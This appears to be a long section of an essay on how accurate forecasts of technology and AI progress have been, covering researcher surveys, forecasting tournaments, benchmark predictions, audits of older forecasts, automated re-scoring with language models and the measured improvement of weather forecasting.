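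The optimism of Good, Minsky and Simon is a reason to be wary of enthusiastic experts, but it wasn't typical of their colleagues. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, when machines would reach adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, much later than the quotations from the 1960s suggest.

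Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive soon, partly because they remembered the failed forecasts. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One of these saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. People who describe the history of AI as a series of failed promises of human-level machines are therefore combining optimism about human-level AI with optimism about narrower programs.

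### A database of predictions and an error in its analysis

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) was the first large analysis of AI forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave enough information to work out a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala converted each of these 95 into a single median date to compare them.

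"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The data did not support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They did support the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common prediction. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this finding as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

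That finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

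Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's background.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build general AI now appear twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. One explanation is self-selection, since someone who thinks general AI is a century away will probably work on something else. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers AI predictions fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

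The corrected table doesn't show which group was right. A forecast made in 2010 of AI within 10 to 25 years covers 2020 to 2035, and that period hasn't ended. The optimists of the 1960s were wrong, but those of 2010 may prove more accurate than their more cautious colleagues. Similarly, many people always say "about 20 years", but that doesn't show that those who say it now are wrong. If human-level AI arrives, people who made that forecast 20 years earlier will have been correct.

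Turing's 1950 forecast, the oldest that Armstrong and Sotala discuss, also shows how hard it can be to score a dated prediction about intelligence. Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. A 30% tolerance window extends Turing's 50 years to 65, or until 2015, so the forecast would count as a hit. But many researchers thought that the boy's supposed age and poor English had excused the program's evasive answers. Language models passed much more convincingly in 2024 and 2025, after the window had closed.

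Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined famous cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Their conclusion agrees with the comparison of experts and models on energy costs, but for AI it rests on a few well-known predictions, which became famous partly because they were bold.

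### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys avoid this problem by asking many researchers instead of collecting the views of those who chose to publish a forecast. In 2016 Grace and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and included more conferences in 2023.

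The researchers asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
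| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns should be nearly the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Instead, small changes in wording moved the answer by 69 years, from 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply to 2116 for the last occupation. The respondents are experts in machine learning, but few study the economy or practise forecasting, and many had probably never considered the question before.

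The changes over time are more informative than the dates. The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The forecast horizon shrank from 45 years to 38 and then 24, so researchers were responding to evidence rather than always placing AI the same number of years away. The size of the last change suggests that they had not expected systems like ChatGPT so soon.

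Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but Grace and her colleagues also asked about narrower tasks. For some of these, the predicted date has passed or AI achieved the task early. The table shows four tasks from the 2016 survey.

| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
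| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | About 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, where the best human scored 90 |

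The poker forecast was close, the mathematics forecast was about 25 years too late, and the laundry forecast was too early. Laundry is the kind of work that Simon had expected to stay with people. Four tasks are too few to give a hit rate, especially because the selection favours clear outcomes. They suggest that an average error for "AI" would hide large errors in opposite directions, depending on whether a task needs words and symbols or manual work.

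In 2023 the team added an item on solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. The researchers surveyed gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by about 2050, a later date than for almost any other task in the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, but a related proof that Buckmaster released in November also relied heavily on AI.

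The forecast date, 27 years after the survey, was therefore about 24 years too late. The researchers had given only an even chance of success by that date, so one early success doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated. But they expected most of the other tasks within ten years. They had predicted that AI would do much of the physical and office work on the list before it solved any of the famous mathematics problems, and it solved one of those problems first.

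### Forecasts of test scores in 2021

Forecasts of results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems, are much easier to score than forecasts of "human-level" intelligence. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts from people on Hypermind, a professional forecasting platform. They gave probabilities for the best score any system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years.

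| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

When the forecasters answered, the best score on MATH was about 7%. Their median forecast for 2025 was 52%, which greatly underestimated the pace of progress, as Google's Minerva model came within two percentage points of that score three years early. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high their 2025 forecast was, so the forecasters were not unusually pessimistic.

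Forecasters don't always underestimate progress in AI. Steinhardt's contest also had two questions on recognising images and video, and progress was slower than expected on the one that tested whether systems could resist deliberately misleading images. With only four questions, the contest is mainly evidence of how unpredictable language models were at that time. Forecasters had hardly any trend in MATH scores to extend, because the benchmark was only a few months old.

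### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate and other risks. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate forecasts.

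The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, to learn whether this skill could be an early sign of accuracy on questions that nobody can settle for decades. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But someone can be good at predicting a group's opinion even when the group is wrong, as this one turned out to be about AI.

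By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results. The Brier scores in the table treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
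| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did far worse than someone who gave every result a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' median date for an olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

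The Brier score understates the difference between the two olympiad forecasts. The experts gave the event a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the other forecast of 2.3%. The logarithmic rule used in some prediction markets shows this difference more clearly. With stakes of 100, a trader who raised the probability from 2.3% to 8.6% would have gained 132 points when the systems succeeded. Raising it by the same number of percentage points from 50% would have gained only about 12.

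An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such event doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong. Four surprises are stronger evidence, but they were not independent, because better language models raised all four scores together. Under the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four happening could therefore have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. If the results had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000. It is fair to conclude that participants made one large mistake, underestimating the pace of progress in language models, and that it made all four forecasts worse.

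The questions were harder because participants could not update their forecasts after October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But they made many of their forecasts after the MATH result of June 2022, which had shown that progress could be much faster than professionals expected.

### Why the experts and superforecasters tied

The experts clearly beat the superforecasters on these four AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

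Forecasts of climate technology help explain the tie. Both groups were too optimistic, especially the experts. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

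On all of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate when the technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it didn't. General optimism about technology could explain this pattern, even if the experts had no special knowledge of AI. A fairer test of their knowledge would be whether they could tell in advance which technologies would speed up. Six questions are too few to determine that, and the AI and climate experts were mostly different people.

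Members of the public did much worse than experts or superforecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either of two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than the no-change baseline, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend baseline.

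The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The overall comparison therefore hides the problem that matters most to a planner, which is that a rule can be right about most questions and still be useless on the few about rapid change.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of any of the long-range risks. Their accuracy about 2024 therefore can't yet help readers decide whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists about 2100.

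### How far participants changed their minds

The median expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The figures for a catastrophe were 20% and 9%. The groups differed most about AI. Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants, although the tournament offered money for persuading others.

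The format may partly explain why the participants hardly converged. Participants who discussed the announcement online described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and had forgotten the reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Another would have preferred calls in which people could examine their assumptions together. Dalkey's students in the 1960s had converged too easily towards their group's median, but many of these participants already held firm views on the subject and had reputations or identities connected with those views.

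The sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Neither group's median should therefore be treated as the opinion of experts or good forecasters in general.

Estimates of very small probabilities may also depend on the form of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experienced forecasters would be less affected, but the tournament did not test this. If even a small part of the effect applies to them, it may explain some of the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk.

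The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. A well-known model estimates when AI will transform the economy from the price of computing, spending on computing and improvements in algorithms. When the superforecasters' forecasts of those quantities are used, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformation by 2070. But when asked directly for the chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by then, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but then most of their scepticism must have come from something other than their forecasts of its inputs.

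The next set of questions has a deadline of 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Naming a judge avoids an argument about definitions, but the outcome then depends on one person's opinion.

### Newer panels, yearly surveys and scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of more than 300 experts who answer new questions about AI every few weeks or months. Regular questions let researchers see when opinions change and compare the changes with events, which they couldn't do with the 2022 tournament. Panel members gave AI about a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or giving substantial help with one, by 2040. OpenAI's result in 2026 gives this forecast a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The score doesn't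 account for the event coming 14 years before the deadline, so it isn't evidence that the panel foresaw the timing.

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked about 400 people to forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and other measures for the end of the year. They slightly overestimated progress on several benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. After the surprises of 2022 and 2023, forecasters had apparently raised their expectations about capability, in some cases too far. A one-year horizon also leaves much less room for error than the three years in the olympiad question.

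Some forecasters write detailed scenarios instead of answering separate questions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In early 2026 members of the team compared the scenario's first year with actual events and estimated that progress on the measurable items had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months.

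The team deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable score, but it scored its own forecast. The first year of a scenario is also the easiest to predict, and the most dramatic events come later. A single figure for pace combines steps that may speed up or slow down separately. Even so, the predicted pace was only about 1.5 times the actual pace. That error is small compared with Simon and Newell's on chess, where success took four times as long as they predicted.

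### Applications that came later than expected

Forecasters who underestimated AI systems' test scores have often expected larger practical effects than those that followed. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, expected more than a million self-driving taxis on the roads in 2020.

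Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast that such taxis would exist by then would have been right. But human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides in 2021, and Waymo took years to expand to a handful of cities. Each new city required testing, permission and vehicles, and even a rare mistake could injure someone. Zimmer and Musk were also promoting their companies, which gave them a reason to name early dates.

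Another well-known forecast concerned radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places for radiologists. In tests, software did detect some conditions as well as specialists. But hospitals had to know that it would work on their own machines and patients, someone had to accept legal responsibility, and demand for scans kept growing. Hinton later said that he had been speaking only about analysing images and had been wrong about the timing.

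His mistake resembles the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's automation estimates, because both infer how many people a job will employ from what machines can do. His forecast about ability may have been only a few years too early. His advice about training was much worse, since a student who followed it would have avoided a profession that was short of staff.

In 2025 the research organisation METR measured this kind of error in a small experiment. It recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, economists predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so all three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and later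 tools are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about programming in late 2026. But it is a rare case in which a controlled experiment tested several groups' forecasts of an economic effect of AI.

A better AI model can raise a test score immediately, but its economic effects still depend on the kinds of conditions that made earlier forecasts about bank tellers wrong. Forecasters who respond to past underestimates of test scores by making all their AI predictions earlier will therefore make their errors about economic effects worse.

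### How far informed forecasters still differ

In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. This is a more promising use of short-range forecasts than adding up scores, because both sides agree beforehand which evidence would count.

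Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk from AI. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance that AI would escape human control and take over by 2100, provided no earlier catastrophe prevented its development. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. A takeover need not kill that many people, but this difference between the questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

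By late 2026, rapid progress in mathematics had led some people to expect advanced AI sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel published the same month as the article, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, but also saw about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

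## Comparing old and new forecasts on equal terms

The simplest test of progress would be to compare scores for forecasts from the 1960s and the 2020s. The table lists the main scores.

| Forecasts | Made | Horizon | Subject | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise's American sample | 1890–1940 | Varied | Inventions and their effects | Had come true or were on the way | Under half |
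| Kahn and Wiener's list | 1967 | 33 years | Technology | Average rating by Albright's eight judges | 45% |
| Japan's first five surveys | 1971–1991 | Up to 30 years | Science and technology | Specialists' grades about 20 years later | 28%, falling to 10%, fully realised |
| STAR 21 | 1992 | Mostly 10–15 years | Army technology | Army scientists' verdict of "about right" | 33% |
| Kott and Perconti's sample | 1990s | 20–30 years | Ground warfare | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
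| Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 | 1999 | 20 years | Computing and society | Volunteers' ratings | 12% of ratings "true" |
| Fye and colleagues' sample | Before 2011 | 11–20 years | Technology | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins's sample | 1964–2000 | 10 years or more | Six subjects | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts | Past data | 10 years | Costs of 62 technologies | Size of the error | Off by a factor of about 1.5 |
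| Nuclear experts studied by Tetlock and colleagues | 1988 and 1997 | 25 years | New nuclear powers | Brier score | 0.05 |
| Good Judgment Project, second year | 2012–2013 | Months | Mostly politics | Brier score | 0.095 for superforecasters in mid-question |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | 2022 | Up to 3 years | AI test results | Brier score | 0.82 for superforecasters, 0.58 for experts |

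No two rows have the same horizon, subject and scoring rule. The two rows on military technology come closest. Both sets of forecasts date from around the 1990s and senior Army scientists judged both, yet the STAR 21 forecasts scored 33% and those in Kott and Perconti's sample scored 76%. The reviewers of STAR 21 applied a stricter standard than Kott and Perconti, who gave full credit for one tested system in any developed country. Kott and Perconti's sample may also have contained easier predictions. If scores for forecasts from the same period can differ by 43 percentage points, a smaller difference between periods could easily come from the scoring.

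Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the table, depending on which forecasts they compare. Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks like the start of rapid progress when compared with Kott and Perconti's 76%, but of a collapse when compared with Kurzweil's 12%. The tournament scores cannot resolve this, because most of the older forecasts did not include probabilities.

### The 2018 audit by decade

Mullins applied one rule to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She did not compare decades, but her counts for each document make the comparison possible. The regrouping below is new arithmetic, not a finding of her audit. The last column shows how much each result depends on a single document.

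| Documents from | Successes | Verified forecasts | Hit rate | Hit rate without one unusual document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 40 | 133 | 30% | 40% without the RAND study |
| 1970s | 66 | 178 | 37% | 31% without *Outlook for Space* |
| 1980s | 27 | 66 | 41% | 34% without Battelle's farming forecasts |
| 1990 on | 19 | 54 | 35% | 38% without the IPCC report |

(The counts add up to 431 forecasts, four fewer than the audit's total.)

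The apparent rise in the hit rate until the 1980s, and the fall after that, could be due to chance. If the true rate had been the same in every period, differences at least this large would occur about 43% of the time. Without the four unusual documents, the hit rate is higher for the 1960s than for any later period.

The samples are too small to show that accuracy stayed the same. The change in accuracy between the 1960s documents and those from 1990 on could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 20. The real uncertainty is larger, because forecasts in the same document often share assumptions.

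The regrouping also covers much more than technology. The documents most concerned with technology date from 1964 to 1976, while those from 1980 on deal mainly with farming, population, the economy and the climate. Mullins counts successes by document and by subject, but not by both, so anyone comparing only the technology forecasts would have to go back to the individual verdicts.

Methods and horizons also differ between decades. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 had a window of almost ten years on either side, because they were looking 33 years ahead. A United Nations study of the world economy, published in 1990, also made forecasts for 2000, but their window was only three years. The hit rates were 38% and 39%. By the audit's method, random guessing would score about 35% at Kahn and Wiener's horizon and 12% at the United Nations'. The later forecasts therefore beat guessing by much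 more, but they looked only ten years ahead, which is easier, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from better forecasting or the shorter horizon.

### Japan's surveys over the same period

Japan's surveys form a more consistent series because the government repeated the same kind of exercise with similar questions. The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, while the share at least partly realised stayed at roughly two-thirds.

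The drop in fully realised forecasts probably exaggerates any loss of skill, since later surveys contained more distant forecasts and assessors may have become stricter. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that the few 1991 topics that came true had high importance ratings, so the quality of the successes may have risen as their number fell. But important developments are not necessarily hard to foresee, and NISTEP's figures show that important topics from the 1971 survey also came true more often than unimportant ones, so forecasters' success with important topics was not new.

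Neither the audit nor the surveys show a clear improvement. But nearly all of these forecasts date from 1991 or earlier, at least two decades before the Good Judgment Project began. If newer methods have made long-range forecasts more accurate, neither record would show it.

### Re-scoring old predictions with language models

A better comparison would score technology forecasts from every decade by the same rules. This has been too much work to do by hand, since Arb Research needed weeks to score just three authors' forecasts. Language models could greatly reduce that work.

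Spicer tried this on a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 technology-related predictions in it, and a language model found 15. Ten predictions matched, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement on scores could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

Even that range may be too favourable. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted its instructions a few times to bring the two sets of scores closer, which is partly why they agree. These adjustments may also have made the model's scores less accurate, since Luu had criticised Arb for being too lenient.

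The model was also inconsistent in what it counted as a prediction. One version found 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and a later version found 12 to 17. An auditor would have to settle on one list of predictions before scoring them, or the hit rate could change from run to run.

A larger experiment shows how cheap grading could become. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, used GPT-5.1 to grade 930 discussions from a technology forum in December 2015. For each one, the model summarised what had happened since and gave commenters letter grades. The job took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents per discussion. At that price, re-scoring the 435 forecasts in the 2018 audit would cost less than $30. But Karpathy reports no comparison with human graders, so the accuracy of the grades is unknown.

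Under the instructions, the model had to use "our benefit of hindsight" and pick out the most prescient comments. A scorer needs hindsight to decide whether a prediction came true, but has to set it aside to judge how difficult the prediction was. One discussion was about the launch of OpenAI. A model with information about OpenAI's later success may give a high grade to an enthusiastic comment even if the commenter had poor reasons for it. Spicer did not ask the model to rate difficulty, and expected rating it to be trickier than sorting predictions into categories.

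People also find it hard to judge the past by what was known at the time. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three expert readers decided whether passages generated by language models were plausible for a writer in 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but they called most passages plausible, so they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. In *Chronologic* (2026), a ranking based on automated judgements matched human readers' preferences 68.9% of the time, about as often as the readers matched each other. This is encouraging for automated scoring, but because the readers often disagreed, matching them is a low standard for this kind of judgement. Neither study scored forecasts.

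Muehlhauser suggested comparing old forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same period. Nobody can run that poll now, but a language model trained only on texts from 1964 or earlier might eventually provide a rough substitute. It would mostly reflect the views of people who published. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, further training seemed to make a model's passages more plausible for their period, but the experiment could not show whether it helped enough.

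Before anyone relies on automated scores, researchers should test them on forecasts that several people have scored independently under written rules. They should finish adjusting the model's instructions before that test, and give separate verdicts for strict and lenient readings. Otherwise the model could reproduce one group's leniency across thousands of forecasts.

### The argument that newer methods have improved forecasting

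Because the old records cannot settle the question, the case for improvement depends on what researchers have learned from tournaments. It is a more specific version of Karnofsky's argument that serious modern forecasts should be more reliable than casual old ones, and it has three premises:

1. Tournaments have made short-range forecasts more accurate.
2. The same skill works at horizons of ten years or more.
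3. It also works for transformative technologies.

The Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments are good evidence for the first premise, regardless of whether training and teamwork raised people's ability or only improved their habits. The project showed that trained teams did better than untrained individuals forecasting in the same years, but it didn't compare forecasters in 2012 with those in 1964. Typical forecasts will improve only if forecasters adopt these methods, and few of the AI researchers in recent surveys practise forecasting. Defenders can reply that planners can now choose people with proven records instead of relying on typical forecasts, an option planners in 1964 didn't have.

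The evidence that this skill works over ten years or more is much weaker. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope and the soil. Their best evidence is that nuclear experts could distinguish likely from unlikely nuclear powers 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, calls this result surprising because earlier research had suggested that specialists hardly beat well-informed generalists.

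Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster on subjects where experts had no advantage in short-range forecasts. This finding comes from only two subjects, nuclear weapons and borders. If it holds more generally, a planner could test whether specialists beat generalists over a few years before trusting the specialists' 25-year forecasts.

The 25-year study doesn't test tournament methods, because nobody had selected or trained its participants through earlier tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. The size of the experts' lead depended on a few events, and would have been larger, for example, if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022.

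The 2022 tournament included superforecasters, but it has so far covered only about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individuals failed to beat a simple trend, and that superforecasters were no more accurate overall than experts who had not been selected for forecasting ability. So the result doesn't show that skill in forecasting tournaments gives an advantage, even over that period.

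A direct experiment on long-range questions would take at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. The tournament's next set of outcomes, due in 2030, will extend the record to about eight years.

Evidence on transformative technologies is weaker still, and some of it points the other way. In 2022 the superforecasters gave four AI results an average probability of only 9.7%, and all four happened within three years. This could have been one mistake about language models that forecasters have since corrected, and some newer forecasts support that explanation. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the recent trend in AI systems' Brier scores and projected that the systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January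 2028. In July 2026 the institute reported that they probably had.

That forecast looked about a year ahead and extended a trend that researchers were already measuring. It was more like a forecast of solar panel prices than of a new invention. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* counts emerging technology among the hard cases, where data are sparse and choosing the right question is often "half the battle". The company sells forecasts, so it has little reason to exaggerate how difficult they are, though it was arguing that AI systems had not yet proved themselves on such questions.

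### What improves even if hit rates do not

Better calibration is valuable even when forecasters are no better at telling which technologies will arrive. Suppose a company faces ten possible technologies, two of which will arrive. Preparing for each costs $3 million, and each arrival it hasn't prepared for costs $10 million. If a forecaster gives every technology a 90% chance, the company prepares for all ten and spends $30 million. If a forecaster gives each a 20% chance, the expected loss from not preparing is only $2 million per technology, so the company doesn't prepare and loses $20 million. The second forecast saves the company $10 million, although neither forecast distinguishes between the technologies.

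Clearer questions make mistakes easier to find. Simon could still defend his chess forecast decades later by ignoring its date, but nobody can argue that the 2022 forecasts of AI test scores were right in some looser sense. Later forecasters could learn from the 2022 error because it was measurable. However, a question that is easy to settle may leave out what people most want to know. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser accepts that an imprecise forecast can still express useful expectations, provided everyone understands that it may be impossible to score.

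These gains don't depend on tournament skill lasting for decades. They make forecasters more honest and their forecasts easier to check, but they don't necessarily make the predicted dates more accurate.

### How weather forecasters measured their improvement

Meteorologists, unlike technology forecasters, can show how much their forecasts have improved. Computer-based weather forecasting is about as old as the Delphi method. Researchers at Princeton tested it on past weather in 1950, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954.

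Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?* gives a matching figure for Britain, where a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago. According to Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate*, the average error in predicting a hurricane's position three days ahead has fallen from more than 400 nautical miles in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 80 now.

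Smaller errors could simply mean that recent storms were easier to predict, so the US National Hurricane Center also uses a baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the error of the official forecast and e_b is the error of a simple model. For a storm's path, this model uses its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. If the simple model is wrong by 250 miles and the official forecast by 70, the skill is 72%. The center achieved this figure for Atlantic storms 48 and 60 hours ahead in 2025.

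A baseline helps separate forecasters' skill from the difficulty of the season. In 2025, errors in forecasts of Atlantic storms' strength were larger than the average for the previous five years, but skill measured against the simple model stayed near its record high. Many storms had strengthened unusually fast, so the simple model also did badly. Researchers can run the same baseline on old seasons, and the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) includes official errors back to 1970, but no comparable record exists for technology forecasts.

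Fixed scores also make it easy to judge new methods. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from an AI model alongside those from its physics-based model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model's errors were 5% to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this gave up to a day of extra warning, a gain that would have taken about a decade at the old rate of progress. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) adds that scores are starting to improve more slowly after the initial surge.

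One advantage weather forecasters have over technology forecasters is fast feedback. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual, and could check each one within days. Someone who makes 20-year technology forecasts can learn from at most two rounds of results in a 40-year career.

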